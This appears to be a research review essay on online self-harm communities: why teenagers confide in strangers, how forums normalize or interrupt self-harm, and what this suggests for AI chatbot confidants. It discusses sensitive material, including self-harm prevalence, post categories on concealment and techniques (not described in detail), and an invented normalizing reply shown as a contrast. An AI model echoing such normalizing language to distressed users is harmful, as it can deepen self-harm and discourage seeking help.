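# Lessons from online self-harm communities for how teenagers come to rely on AI confidants

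## Self-harm, online spaces and AI confidants

Self-harm means deliberately injuring or poisoning oneself, whatever the intent. It usually begins in the early teens, and most young people who do it never reach a hospital. Since the 1990s some of them have talked about it online with strangers who also self-harm, and researchers have studied those conversations for more than twenty years. Many teenagers now tell a chatbot instead. Research on this is at an early stage, so the older work on communities is a useful place to start. It describes what young people gained from confiding in strangers, what made some of them worse and what moved some towards help. It is less clear how much of this applies to AI confidants, meaning chatbots that people tell about their private troubles, because chatbots differ sharply from online communities in some ways.

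A reader who is in distress or thinking about self-harm should contact a local crisis line or emergency service.

### What the terms mean

Moran, Chandler and colleagues (2024) adopted the broad definition above in *The Lancet Commission on self-harm*, after five years of reviewing the field. They treat self-harm as a behaviour, not a psychiatric diagnosis. People self-harm to soothe themselves, manage emotion, communicate something or express who they are, and some describe it as a way of staying alive.

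Much US research uses a narrower category, non-suicidal self-injury, which means deliberate damage to one's own body tissue without any intent to die and for no culturally accepted purpose. This excludes poisoning and suicide attempts. Supporters of the category think a separate label will attract treatment research. Critics reply that "non-suicidal" is misleading, since people who injure themselves without wanting to die still have a raised risk of suicide later, and that busy clinics may turn away anyone who carries the label. Moran and colleagues found no consensus on the category, but concluded that intent is fluid and that non-suicidal self-injury and suicidal behaviour often overlap. The broad definition is also more practical for research on online talk, because researchers can rarely tell from a post or chat message what its writer intended.

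Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from passive wishes to active plans. It overlaps with self-harm, but many people who self-harm are not suicidal at the time. Still, 1.6% of those who go to hospital after self-harm die by suicide within a year, a far higher rate than in the general population. *Global Lifetime and 12-Month Prevalence of Suicidal Behavior*, a meta-analysis of studies from 1989 to 2018, estimated that 14.2% of children and adolescents have suicidal thoughts in a given year.

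### How common self-harm is

Estimates of self-harm depend a good deal on the survey questions used. The same meta-analysis put lifetime prevalence at 22.1% for non-suicidal self-injury but only 13.7% for deliberate self-harm, even though the first is usually defined as part of the second. The two figures come from studies that used different questions and sampled different people.

A more recent pooled estimate comes from Moloney, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Sex Differences in the Global Prevalence of Nonsuicidal Self-Injury in Adolescents*. Across 17 countries, they put non-suicidal self-injury at 17.6% of adolescents outside clinical settings, with 21.3% of girls and 13.7% of boys reporting it. The gap was wide in North America and Europe but absent in Asia.

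Surveys put the share of teenagers in England who have ever self-harmed at between about one in eight and one in three, depending on whom they ask and how they count. *A Self-Harm Awareness Training Module for School Staff* (2025) reports a survey in which 34% of 15-year-olds said they had hurt themselves on purpose at some point, up from 22% in 2014. *Utilization and Acceptability of Formal and Informal Support for Adolescents Following Self-Harm* (Geulayov, Borschmann and colleagues, 2022) found a rate of 12.5% among 10,560 pupils aged 12 to 18 in the south of England. Over half of those pupils were younger than 15, and the study counted only those who described an act that met its criteria. This excluded 999 pupils who had answered yes, most of whom had left the description blank. The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity, asked nearly 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales about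 the past year, and in that time 14% reported self-harm and 12% had thought about ending their life (*One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support*).

In March 2026, Natasha Saunders and colleagues at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, reviewed 42 studies from 12 high-income countries and found that health-care visits for self-injury among people under 24 had risen by an average of 3.5% a year, over periods of up to 25 years. Self-reported self-injury also rose, by about 2.5% a year, so the increase probably reflects more than a change in who goes to hospital.

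The trend over the last few years is less clear. *Trends in psychological distress among adolescents in Ireland* (Dooley, Arseneault and colleagues, 2026) found that 12.1% of pupils aged 15 to 19 had self-harmed repeatedly, meaning five or more times. That rate was still rising in 2022/23, when suicide attempts had already fallen back to their pre-pandemic level. But *Self-harm incidence among children and young people 2019–2023*, which used health records from Greater Manchester, found that recorded self-harm among 10–24-year-olds was 28% lower for males and 15% lower for females in 2023 than before the pandemic. The latest US government figures also show drops in sadness and suicide risk among teenagers, though critics say the release left out key data (Wise, 2026, *CDC Teen Depression Report Shows Drops. Key Data Is Missing*).

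### Who finds out

Researchers often describe self-harm as an iceberg. Deaths by suicide are the visible tip, hospital visits lie just above the waterline, and the largest part, self-harm that no service records, lies below it. In Ireland, about 6% of adolescents who self-harm reach hospital, according to *Age of first self-harm act in childhood and adolescence*; estimates for England range from 10% to 20%. *A Systematic Review of Social Media Use* (Dyson, Hartling and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which 5% to 25% of young people who self-harmed sought or received health care of any kind. Those who do reach services don't all receive the same treatment. In October 2026, the National Children's Bureau's *Black, Asian and disadvantaged young people less likely to receive support* reported that young people in these groups were less likely than their peers to receive psychological therapy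 after self-harm.

Those who tell anyone mostly tell friends. Geulayov and colleagues asked the pupils who had self-harmed where they had ever found support afterwards, and let them name several sources:

| Source of support after self-harm | Share of pupils who had self-harmed |
|---|---|
| Friends | 35.9% |
| Parent, step-parent or carer | 25.0% |
| School nurse or welfare staff | 13.6% |
| Specialist child and adolescent mental health services | 12.1% |
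| Website or online forum | 8.6% |
| Family doctor | 7.4% |
| Telephone helpline | 4.0% |
| No one | 38.3% |

Friends had long been the most common confidants for teenagers who self-harmed. *Help-seeking before and after episodes of self-harm* (Fortune, Sinclair and Hawton, 2008) surveyed 5,293 English pupils aged 15 and 16. Of those who had self-harmed, 40% had turned to friends and only 11% to family. The pattern can differ among teenagers already in treatment. In *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample*, about half of the adolescents who had told someone about self-injury had told a parent, and about a quarter had told a peer.

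The English pupils were more than twice as likely to have used a website or forum as to have called a helpline, but they rated online support as less helpful than support from people they knew or from professionals. Their survey, from the summer of 2020, did not list chatbots as a possible source of support. In the Youth Endowment Fund's later survey, a quarter of teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales had used a chatbot for mental health support in the previous year.

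### From message boards to chatbots

An online self-harm community is a forum, hashtag, group or app where people who self-harm talk to one another, usually under pseudonyms. The early ones were message boards. Dyson and colleagues reviewed 26 studies, with data going back to 1994, and 19 of them covered message boards or discussion forums. Users had started about two thirds of those forums, and professionals ran some of the others. People joined, wrote at length and learned the group's customs. They could be warm with one another while staying guarded about their identities.

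In the 2010s much of this activity moved to Tumblr and Instagram. Self-harm communities took to these platforms partly because both are built around images, according to *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* (Marchant et al., 2021). Hashtags replaced message-board membership, and anyone who searched for one could see the posts. In one study in the review, the results for a single hashtag rose from about 900,000 to 1.5 million between two counts, and only a third of the self-harm hashtags studied brought up a content warning. Harmful material tended to gather on platforms that combined anonymity and easy image search with little moderation. After appeals from bereaved parents, Instagram and other platforms began to remove or blur such images.

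On today's large platforms, teenagers can come across self-harm content without joining a group or searching for it, because software selects much of what appears in their feeds. In the Youth Endowment Fund's *Children, violence and vulnerability (2026)*, teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales reported spending an average of 4.3 hours a day on social media, and 17-year-olds reported 4.8.

Two kinds of chatbot can become a teenager's confidant. One is the general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which a teenager may open for homework and end up telling about a bad night. The other is the companion app, such as Character.AI or Replika, which offers a friend, partner or fictional character and is made for personal conversation.

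### Seven dynamics

Seven dynamics recur in the research on communities, and they give a way of comparing communities with chatbots.

- Disclosure at low social cost: a teenager can talk about self-harm without a parent, teacher or classmate learning of it.
- Validation: the reply treats the person's distress as real and understandable.
- Normalization: self-harm comes to seem ordinary, expected or part of who one is.
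- Exchange of practical information: people pass on what they know, which ranges from how to find treatment to details that make self-harm easier to do or to hide.
- Imitation and comparison: people copy what they see, or measure their own distress and injuries against those of others.
- Interruption by peers or moderators: someone in the space does something that delays or reduces self-harm, or that moves a person towards help.
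- Growing reliance: a person turns to the same source more and more often, sometimes in place of other people.

These effects are hard to sort into good and bad, and a single reply can produce two of them. Users of one message board in the review by Dyson and colleagues considered it an important source of support, but replies to posts about harmful behaviour tended to play down how serious it was, so the same messages both comforted users and normalized the behaviour.

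### How a chatbot differs from a community

Some members of an online self-harm community answer posts and others only read them, so a person who writes about self-harm is also showing it to people who may be at risk themselves. Dyson and colleagues found that people who came for support often went on to give it, and felt more capable and useful as a result. Some also felt that they would let the others down if they harmed themselves again after so much encouragement. On one forum that professionals had set up, ordinary members were more likely than the moderators to challenge a worrying post.

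A teenager talking to a chatbot is the only person in the conversation, with no other members to copy or compete with and no bystander who might notice that something is wrong. The chatbot answers within seconds at any hour, whereas a forum may be empty at three in the morning. The teenager does not have to support anyone in return, which spares them other people's crises but also takes away the chance to help someone. Some chatbots store details from earlier conversations and may bring up something the user said weeks ago, while others start from nothing each time.

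The companies that run Instagram and Tumblr decide which users' words to show and which to remove, whereas a chatbot company's training and settings shape every reply. A careless answer on a forum comes from one member, and another member can contradict it. A flaw in a chatbot can recur in many private conversations at once, where no one is in a position to object, although the company can also correct it for everyone with a single update.

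### What each kind of study can show

Interviews and surveys can show why young people confide in someone and what they feel they got from it, but they depend on memory and on who agrees to take part. In one survey in the review by Dyson and colleagues, 41.8% of respondents said that belonging to an online group had reduced their self-harm. They may be right, but people harmed by a group have often left it before researchers arrive. Analyses of posts record what people wrote, but miss those who only read and whatever happened after the writer logged off. Longitudinal studies follow the same people over time, so they can show whether exposure came before a change in self-harm, but even then, teenagers who are already getting worse may be more likely to seek out these spaces. In simulated-user tests, researchers pose as a distressed teenager and score a chatbot's replies. This measures how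 the tested version responds, but not what a real teenager would do with the answer. Trials randomly assign people to different versions of a space, so they provide the best evidence on whether a design change helps, provided they measure an outcome that matters and run long enough to detect a change in it.

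## Why young people tell strangers online: interviews and surveys

In the survey by Geulayov and colleagues, more than a third of the English pupils who had self-harmed had not found support from anyone. Interviews help explain why so many keep quiet, and why some tell a stranger what they have not told a parent.

### What it costs to tell someone offline

Klineberg, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *How do adolescents talk about self-harm*, interviewed 30 pupils aged 15 and 16 at four schools in East London. They gave 319 pupils a questionnaire in class and used the answers to choose whom to interview, which let them reach teenagers they would not have found through a clinic or forum. Eleven of the 30 had self-harmed repeatedly, nine had done so once and ten never had.

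Most of those who had self-harmed had been reluctant to tell anyone, and many struggled to describe it even in the interview. Some thought there was nothing to discuss. Others expected people to call them a "weirdo" or use it against them later, and one girl cared only that her parents didn't find out, because they "would have gone mental". These fears had some basis, since several pupils who had never self-harmed called it stupid or attention-seeking.

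Pupils also feared losing control over who knew. One 15-year-old girl described how a friend found out about her self-harm and the head of year heard about it without her knowledge. Soon her form tutor, another member of staff and her mother knew as well. She thought the school had handled it reasonably well and could see that her friend wanted to get her help, but she disliked that staff then treated her as if she had a disability. Other pupils said that teachers were easy to reach but hard to trust, since many lived locally and would probably pass the news on. A 16-year-old girl said she could hardly phone a confidential service with her mother or brother in the room, and thought email or online chat would be better.

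Some pupils who had since stopped self-harming told Klineberg and colleagues that they felt more understood once others knew, including one girl who had not wanted anyone to know. Teenagers may therefore overestimate the downsides of telling someone, though pupils for whom it went badly may have been less willing to talk to a researcher about it.

Many teenagers worry about the person they would tell as much as about themselves. In the school survey by Fortune and colleagues, some girls feared that the truth would hurt their families, and one had played down a serious episode for that reason. Students in *'Am I really the priority here?'* (2024), a study of help-seeking at university, were more secretive about self-harm than about other mental health problems. Their partners and families became very distressed when they heard about it, and the students felt this as pressure to stop. This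 made them feel guilty and more likely to hide their self-harm.

Professionals can make it even riskier to disclose self-harm. For *Seeing us Beyond the Cuts*, Sold and Refaeli (2025) interviewed 16 Israeli women aged 18 to 26 who had stopped harming themselves between eight months and six years earlier. One had lived in a group home where staff discovered her self-harm and threatened to send her to a psychiatric hospital if it happened again. She continued to harm herself and felt she could no longer tell anyone.

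### What typing to strangers makes possible

In *Exploring the Therapeutic Affordances of Self-Harm Online Support Communities*, Coulson, Bullock and Rodham (2017) asked members what they got from these communities. They approached nine member-run communities, and three (two forums and a Facebook community) agreed to post an invitation. The 94 respondents were aged 13 to 63, with a mean age of 23.5, and 94% were female.

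Coulson and colleagues sorted the answers into five affordances, meaning things that an object or medium allows a person to do. They took the five from earlier research on how people with chronic pain use social media.

| Affordance | What it meant to members | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Meeting others who self-harm and supporting one another | 88% |
| Adaptation | Using the community when circumstances called for it, such as at night or on a waiting list | 51% |
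| Exploration | Learning about self-harm and ways of coping with urges | 47% |
| Narration | Writing about one's own experience and reading about other people's | 46% |
| Self-presentation | Controlling what to reveal, and to whom | 39% |

I wouldn't read much into the exact order.

The percentages show how many respondents mentioned each theme in written answers that averaged between 10 and 20 words, so the 61% who did not mention self-presentation may still have valued it. Two of the five questions asked how the community had helped, and only one asked about problems.

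Members who wrote about self-presentation found it easier to open up to a stranger than to someone they had known all their lives. Some said they could be more honest online, and one found it easier to type a feeling than to say it aloud. The Facebook community offered less privacy. Some members had hesitated even to "like" its page because their contacts could see it.

The preference for typing also appears on general mental health forums. Glossop, Lindroos Čermáková and colleagues (2026), in *Who uses mental health support forums, and why?*, interviewed 20 users of seven British forums, including adults. Several had already tried helplines, therapy or support groups and found having to speak was the obstacle. Typing gave them time to think, and nobody expected an immediate reply. It also suited people who were deaf or autistic, or too upset to talk. Some younger users had grown used to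 talking online during the pandemic lockdowns and found face-to-face conversation harder afterwards.

Most of the young people interviewed for *Barriers and Enablers to Young People's Posting, Responding, and Reading Behaviors* (2025) named anonymity as a main reason they could post on mental health forums or reply to others. Yet many forums are open to any reader. Jacob, Evans and Scourfield (2017), in *The influence of online images on self-harm*, explain this with the media researcher Sonia Livingstone's idea that privacy, to young people, means control over who knows what about them. A post that thousands of strangers can read may therefore feel more private than talking to one teacher who knows the pupil's mother.

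### Three motives, and convenience

People who confide in strangers online tend to give three kinds of reason: they want to avoid the consequences of telling someone they know, they have no one to tell, or they want to talk to people who have been through the same thing. *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* (Robinson, La Sala and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 3,549 people in early 2024, gives a rough idea of how common each kind is. Among those who had experienced self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or had supported someone who had, 14.1% had sought support on social media. Those who had sought support could choose several reasons from a list. Robinson and colleagues did not group the reasons by motive, but most of them fit one of the three kinds above.

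| Motive | Reason chosen | Aged 15–25 (141 people) | Aged 26 and over (126 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Free and easy to access | 51.8% | 37.3% |
| Cost of telling | Not wanting to worry or burden friends and family | 47.5% | 38.1% |
| Cost of telling | An environment free of stigma | 32.6% | 28.6% |
| Shared experience | Connecting with people who had similar experiences | 42.6% | 39.7% |
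| No one to tell | No one to talk to in person | 35.5% | 31.7% |
| No one to tell | Unable to get professional support | 19.1% | 20.6% |

With so few respondents, gaps of a few percentage points mean little. Still, young people's most common reason was convenience, which hardly features in theories about stigma and shame. Nearly half of them also said they were sparing friends and family, so many presumably had someone they could have told.

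Some people have no close friend or relative to tell, and others live among people who have noticed nothing. For *I just finally wanted to belong somewhere*, Brown, Fischer and colleagues (2020) wrote to 100 randomly chosen Instagram users who had posted pictures of self-injury under German hashtags. Fifty-nine, with an average age of 16.7, completed an anonymous interview by chat. One had posted because "no one in my real life noticed" how badly they needed help. In *The Punished Self, the Unknown Self, and the Harmed Self*, Stänicke (2021) found a similar feeling among 19 girls aged 13 to 18 who were already in treatment in Norway. One of the three main themes in their accounts was that they had been harmed and no one cared.

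Others go online because they cannot reach a professional. One respondent in the survey by Coulson and colleagues had joined a community while on a long waiting list, and another used it at night, when her counsellor was unavailable. Some of the people Glossop and colleagues interviewed had turned to a forum only as a last resort and would rather have spoken to a clinician. They saw using the forum as a sign that care had failed, and it sometimes made them feel more isolated.

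Wanting to find people with the same experience was the most common motive on Instagram. Of the 59 users, 34 gave social connection as a reason for posting their first picture, while nine gave disclosure. Many felt that other users understood them much better than family or friends did. This is the motive a chatbot is least able to satisfy, because it has never self-harmed and cannot truthfully claim to know what that is like.

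### Which came first, self-harm or the search

Jacob and colleagues studied what young people find when they go online. They recruited through Facebook adverts aimed at young people in Wales, including those whose listed interests suggested a link with self-harm. The adverts appeared on 41,988 accounts, and 21 people aged 16 to 24 took part, 18 of them female. Participants had begun to self-harm at 13 on average.

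Most had self-harmed before they looked it up. They typically began with a general search, trying to make sense of what they were doing, and came across communities from there. A smaller number encountered material on self-harm first, while searching for advice about emotional distress.

Several said that the communities had then made self-harm routine. One 19-year-old woman kept hers completely secret offline, while people online supported her and treated it as an ordinary part of the day. Her self-harm became more severe, and she connected this to the online support. She had found the acceptance that the East London pupils doubted they would get from the people around them, but it came from people who saw no great problem in what she was doing.

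These findings are darker than those of Coulson and colleagues, some of whose respondents said they now self-harmed less or had fewer urges. Recruitment probably explains part of the difference. Coulson and colleagues heard from current members of actively moderated support communities. Jacob and colleagues also interviewed people who had never joined such a group, and nearly three quarters of their interviewees went online mainly for images, which is quite different from writing to a forum and waiting for an answer.

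Wang, Rheinberger and colleagues (2025), in *Young Australian Women’s Views on Peer Support for Self-Harm*, collected accounts of both benefit and harm from 27 women aged 18 to 24, 15 of whom were still self-harming. They recruited the women through the website and social media of the Black Dog Institute, a mental health research organisation. Some said they felt much less ashamed with people who had also self-harmed. Another woman had joined a community app at 12, took in what other users shared about their own self-harm, and now thinks the app did her more harm than good.

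A few of the women in the Israeli study said they had started self-harming only after learning about it online. Sold and Refaeli quote two of them. One first came across self-harm in a Facebook group for writing, to which other users had added her, and she described members triggering one another. The other was already reading a blog site that covered self-harm when a friend from her youth movement said that she self-harmed. The woman tried it within a day or two, so the site's influence can't be separated from the friend's.

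Both women were recalling events from years before, and either might have self-harmed anyway. All the women in the study described painful experiences such as sexual assault, violence at home, bullying or the death of someone close. The internet may better explain how some of them learned of self-harm than why they needed it.

### Why helping others matters

Giving support seems to become more important to members over time. None of the Instagram users Brown and colleagues interviewed had posted their first picture to help others, but five gave this as a reason for continuing. When explaining why they offered help, 48% said it felt good and 37.8% gave purely altruistic reasons.

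One forum user described this change to Glossop and colleagues. When very unwell, the user had posted often and asked for a lot of advice. Once more stable, the user came back mainly to answer others, drawing on that experience, and said that this brought a sense of achievement and made them feel "less useless". But in the accompanying survey of 791 forum users, 29% said that they had wanted to support others from their very first visit.

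Helping may also change how people treat themselves. One woman Wang and colleagues interviewed worked at a walk-in service for people in distress, where she encouraged visitors to delay acting on urges to self-harm or distract themselves. Teaching these strategies helped her manage her own emotions. Another described a friendship in which both were struggling and each expected the other to do better. *Effectiveness and Experiences of Online Mental Health Peer Support for Young People* (2026), a review, likewise lists higher self-esteem and a sense of purpose among the benefits users report.

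None of this proves that helping others reduces self-harm. The forum user above began helping others after getting better, so recovery may lead to helping as much as the reverse. *Impacts of Using Peer Online Forums in Mental Health* (2025), an evaluation of British forums, cites research on volunteering to support the idea that helpers benefit, but also notes that high-quality evidence on peer support is scarce.

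The people receiving help may gain less. Many of the Instagram users had received offers of help, but only about 15% of that group found the conversations useful. Talking to someone with similar problems felt good but changed little in the long run. None of them mentioned being directed to professional help.

Helping can also wear people down. One Australian woman stayed up late on her phone trying to persuade a partner not to self-harm, and her sleep and mental health suffered. Another thought that children of 11 to 14 who were all self-harming could not possibly support one another, because none of them had the knowledge or the strength to spare. One woman had a better experience when the first person she told was a friend who also self-harmed. The friend reacted gently and asked whether she should tell their teacher, which led to further help.

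### Whose accounts these are

Self-selection is a problem for most of these studies. Six of the nine communities that Coulson and colleagues approached declined or never replied. *The barriers and facilitators to the reporting and recording of self-harm* (2023), a systematic review, describes a survey in which young people preferred seeking help online to telling someone in person, partly because it felt more private, but the survey focused on young people who had already sought help for self-harm online.

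Boys are nearly absent from these studies. Only three of the 21 people in the Welsh study were male, and the Israeli and Australian interviews included only women. The Norwegian clinic also invited boys, but fewer of them told their clinicians about self-harm. Little is known about whether boys confide in strangers for the same reasons, or at all.

The participants' ages also make it harder to apply these findings to teenagers. The survey by Coulson and colleagues pools answers from teenagers and middle-aged people. Sold and Refaeli chose women who had stopped self-harming, partly so that the interview would not set them back, but this meant asking adults to recall what they had felt as teenagers. Another limitation is that only nine of the 27 Australian women had direct experience of peer support, and some of the others were describing support they wished they'd had.

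The Instagram interviews come closest to showing what teenagers think while they are still posting. Brown and colleagues reached them by chat on the platform, within about a month of their last self-injury. Instagram has since changed its rules on self-injury pictures, and the researchers say no one could now repeat the study.

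## How online spaces normalize or interrupt self-harm: studies of posts

Posts show how members of these communities talk to one another, usually with no researcher in mind. *The Virtual Cutting Edge* (Whitlock, Powers and Eckenrode, 2006) was one of the earliest large studies of these exchanges. The researchers found 406 self-injury message boards through five search engines and examined 3,219 posts made over two months on some of the busiest (the paper says ten boards in one passage and six in another). Most members of these boards described themselves as female, and 80% gave an age between 14 and 20.

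| What the post contained | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Support for another member | 28.3% |
| Reasons and triggers for self-harm | 19.5% |
| Concealing self-harm | 9.1% |
| Self-harm as an addiction | 8.9% |
| Professional help and treatment | 7.1% |
| Asking for or sharing techniques | 6.2% |

By these counts, members mostly used the boards to comfort one another and talk about what had upset them. The more worrying categories are mixed. About half of the posts on concealment expressed anxiety about being found out. Of the posts on professional help, 44.1% were positive about therapy and 18.7% were negative or discouraged it. Still, posts about techniques were nearly as common as posts about professional help, and a single detailed exchange may affect a reader more than many supportive posts.

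The mix of posts also depends on which boards researchers pick. Whitlock and her co-authors preferred boards with light or moderate moderation, because moderators there would have blocked less content. Across the studies that Dyson and colleagues reviewed, the share of posts about concealment ranged from 2.9% to 50.7%, so no single figure describes all self-harm communities.

### How self-harm comes to seem ordinary

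Normalization doesn't require anyone to recommend self-harm. It can build up from small steps, most of which look harmless or kind.

Normalization often begins with how people describe self-harm. On SharpTalk, a forum that British researchers built for young people who self-harm, members wrote about it as a routine activity and suggested how to be "safe". A newcomer who has been keeping a frightening secret finds others discussing it in the tone they might use for a bad day at school.

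Rodham, Gavin and Miles (2007) analysed 65 posts from the message board mentioned earlier and found that sympathetic replies also played down harmful behaviour. Members' support addressed feelings more than problems. Dyson and colleagues concluded that on this board and on SharpTalk, emotional support and acceptance came at the expense of suggesting other ways to cope. The sympathy is valuable, and a teenager who expected disgust may badly need it. But if the replies are always warm and never question the self-harm, the poster has little reason to think that anything needs to change.

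Comments on self-harm videos were even more one-sided. Lewis, Heath and colleagues (2012) studied 22,311 comments on YouTube. Viewers admired the quality of the video in about 22% of comments and the uploader in 15%, but encouraged or mentioned recovery in fewer than 3%. These percentages come from *Correction* (Marchant, Hawton and colleagues, 2018), which reissues tables from the team's review of young people's internet use and self-harm.

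Over time, members pick up a shared vocabulary, much of it from the language of addiction. In the message board study, 41.7% of the posts that used such language included a count of the time since the writer had last self-harmed. Counting days gives people something to be proud of and others a reason to congratulate them. It also suggests that the urge never really goes away, and some members wrote that they could not control it. They often added that parents and other adults did not understand this, which separates those who know what self-harm is like from everyone else.

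Self-harm can become part of someone's identity. Nearly all members of the boards had an image attached to their username, and some of these images were graphic. Members may also have to show that they belong. Dyson and colleagues found that several communities placed a high value on authenticity. Others accepted a member's self-harm if it seemed to come from "real" problems, but not if it looked like a bid for attention.

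This norm can make it harder to accept help. Members of SharpTalk often acknowledged advice and then rejected it, possibly because a problem with an easy solution might not look real. Horne and Wiggins (2009) found that people on suicide discussion boards established that they were genuine partly by not asking for help outright. Moderators or software that respond only to explicit requests could therefore miss some of the people in most distress.

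Users share practical information along with support, and they don't always see that information as separate and harmful. Some people in the online groups covered by *Effectiveness, acceptability and potential harms of peer support for self-harm* (2022) valued learning how to hide their self-harm as well as how to find treatment. Text can be a problem as well as pictures. One person interviewed for *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (2026) said written descriptions had given them ideas they would not otherwise have had.

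### Whether the same members comfort and harm

Whitlock and colleagues ran a second study to see which kinds of post tended to occur together. They chose 60 frequent posters aged 13 to 22, mostly from boards with little moderation, and coded 50 posts by each. They then calculated correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

Members who offered more support also suggested professional treatment more often, which was the strongest link in the study (0.53), but they were hardly more likely to share self-harm techniques (0.08). Members who shared techniques were more likely to discourage others from telling anyone about their self-harm (0.33).

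The link between techniques and secrecy is uncertain because the study compared 17 measures with one another, and about seven of the 136 pairs would pass the usual test of significance by chance. Discouraging disclosure also correlated with asking for advice on how to stop (0.31), which suggests that the people urging secrecy were not simply hostile to recovery. Some may have told an adult, found that it went badly and wanted to spare others the same, much like the East London girl whose news spread from her friend to half the staff.

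The study is also limited to people who wrote a lot. On four of the ten boards, more than half of the registered members had never posted anything.

### From ordinary to attractive

Normalization can become romanticization, where people see or present a mental health problem as more attractive, interesting or profound than it is. *The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications* (Ndour and Foulkes, 2025) reviewed 61 publications on this. On image-based platforms, some posts paired self-harm with poetic captions, music or black-and-white photography, which made it look less shocking and more meaningful.

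Ndour and Foulkes think peer validation explains part of the appeal of these communities. A teenager who posts about distress may get sympathy, praise and followers, and may come to value the community that provides them. Since the community exists because of the problem, recovery could mean losing both the community and the validation. Some members also compete over whose self-harm is most severe. The young women Wang and colleagues interviewed described similar competition in unmoderated spaces.

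The review suggests that romanticized posts may put teenagers off seeking help, for instance by convincing them that only their online peers understand. But in interviews it describes, young people said these posts made them feel less alone and more able to endure. Ndour and Foulkes argue that making a problem seem normal need not make it desirable. They place attitudes on a spectrum from stigma to romanticization and think the best place is probably the middle, where people can talk about a problem without shame or admiration.

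I find this distinction useful, but there is little evidence on how teenagers move along the spectrum. Forty of the 61 publications gave no specific age range for participants, often because they were essays or analyses of anonymous posts. Many of the studies looked at only one point in time, so they cannot show whether romanticized content makes teenagers worse or attracts those who are already struggling.

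### How members of SharpTalk looked after one another

On SharpTalk, a set of online forums created by researchers, young people interrupted one another's self-harm as well as normalizing it. The 77 young users were 95% female. The researchers had hoped to bring them together with health professionals, and set up separate forums with different proportions of each. The professionals registered but did not take an active part. According to Marchant and colleagues, they lacked confidence and worried about their workload and duty of care. The young people still supported one another through crises, with site moderators in the background.

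*Membership and boundary maintenance on an online self-harm forum* (Smithson, Sharkey and colleagues, 2011) examines how newcomers became members and how others responded to them. Members soon had clear expectations about how people should discuss self-harm and reply to each other. When something seemed wrong, they challenged it themselves or asked the moderators to step in.

Members gave advice carefully. Sharkey and colleagues (2012) examined this through face-work, a sociological term for the effort people make to protect their own and each other's dignity in conversation. Members used endearments, hedges and disclaimers, and made suggestions indirectly. To invent an example, someone might write, "this may be no use to you, but going downstairs to sit with the dog sometimes gets me through the worst of it". The other person can ignore the suggestion without seeming ungrateful, and the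 writer hasn't implied that they are coping badly. Sharkey and colleagues thought this style might help people trust one another enough to offer and accept support.

Gentle advice can also be weak. In another analysis of the forum, Smithson and colleagues found that members often gave unsolicited advice, most of it safe and mundane. Some spaces are much worse. Niwa and Mandrusiak (2012) studied four Facebook groups about self-injury and found that 21.6% of posts mocked people or encouraged self-harm, and that many members responded with anger or defensiveness.

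SharpTalk was probably an unusually favourable setting because it was small and moderated, and its members knew that researchers had set it up. The findings show that young people who self-harm can create protective norms, but not how often they do so on a large commercial platform.

### Lavis and Winter's ethnography

Lavis and Winter (2020), in *#Online harms or benefits*, studied self-harm content on Twitter, Reddit and Instagram using ethnography, which means studying people's interactions where they normally happen. Starting from hashtags and discussion groups, they collected 10,169 posts and nearly 37,000 comments in May 2018 and January 2019. They looked for posts by people aged 10 to 24, estimating age from profiles, slang and mentions of things like school or living with parents. They also used email, WhatsApp or Skype to interview ten young people who had engaged with self-harm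 content.

Peer support was central to these interactions. Most of the young people seemed to have started self-harming before they looked for the content, as in the Welsh interviews by Jacob and colleagues. They wanted to make sense of what they were doing, and many had faced stigma or long waiting lists offline.

The National Elf Service, a website that summarizes mental health research, describes how peers helped one another. They suggested distractions to people who were struggling. They also told people that somebody cared and was available to talk, which users saw as crucial. Support for resisting self-harm was widespread, and people celebrated even small achievements. Users put warnings on distressing posts so that others could decide whether they felt able to read them.

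Users often read a graphic image as a cry for help. They assumed the person who posted it was in great distress and might be unable to put this into words, so they offered support. A researcher who only counted images would have classified the same post as harmful content. In a companion paper, *Looking, but not Listening*, Winter and Lavis argue that online ethnographers should listen to people as well as observe them.

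Users shared information on reducing the harm from self-injury, reasoning that it might happen anyway. This may prevent a serious injury, but it can also reinforce the idea that self-harm is normal. Some helpers felt they were never doing enough or became overwhelmed, and supporting others could trigger their own urges to self-harm.

Lavis and Winter concluded that research should move beyond the idea of contagion, in which seeing self-harm content causes people to self-harm. During their study, Instagram began to take down graphic images, and they saw that this made it harder for other users to notice and support the person who had posted. Lavis said in ACAMH's *Online self-harm content might provide peer support to young people* that "moves to eradicate self-harm content risk being harmful."

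The warning is reasonable, but the study has much better evidence for one side of the trade-off than the other. Researchers can collect comments from people who reply to a graphic post, but they have no record of a 13-year-old who sees the same image, feels worse and closes the app. The study shows that removing posts can deprive some people of support, but not whether that loss outweighs the benefit to people who would otherwise have seen the image.

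### One post and three replies

This invented example shows the difference between normalizing and interrupting self-harm. A 15-year-old writes on a forum late in the evening: "Big fight with Mum and I hurt myself again. I'd got to nineteen days. Nobody here knows and I feel disgusting." Three members reply.

| Kind of reply | What the member writes |
|---|---|
| Normalizing | "Don't feel bad, this is just how people like us get through things. Your family wouldn't get it anyway." |
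| Supportive without challenge | "I'm so sorry, that sounds like a horrible night. Sending hugs. I'm always here if you want to talk." |
| Supportive and interrupting | "I'm so sorry, that sounds like a horrible night, and you're not disgusting. Are you safe now, and does anything need looking at? Those nineteen days still count. Is there anyone you could tell tomorrow? I can help you work out what to say. If you might hurt yourself again tonight, please call a crisis line or emergency services." |

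All three are kind, and the teenager might well like the first one best because it relieves her shame immediately. But it does so by making self-harm part of a group identity ("people like us"), and it discourages her from telling her family.

The second reply is harder to judge. It contains nothing harmful, and on some nights it may be all that a person can take in. But if she posts every week and gets only replies like this, she has company without getting any closer to being safe or telling someone. Other members who read the thread also learn that this is the normal way to respond.

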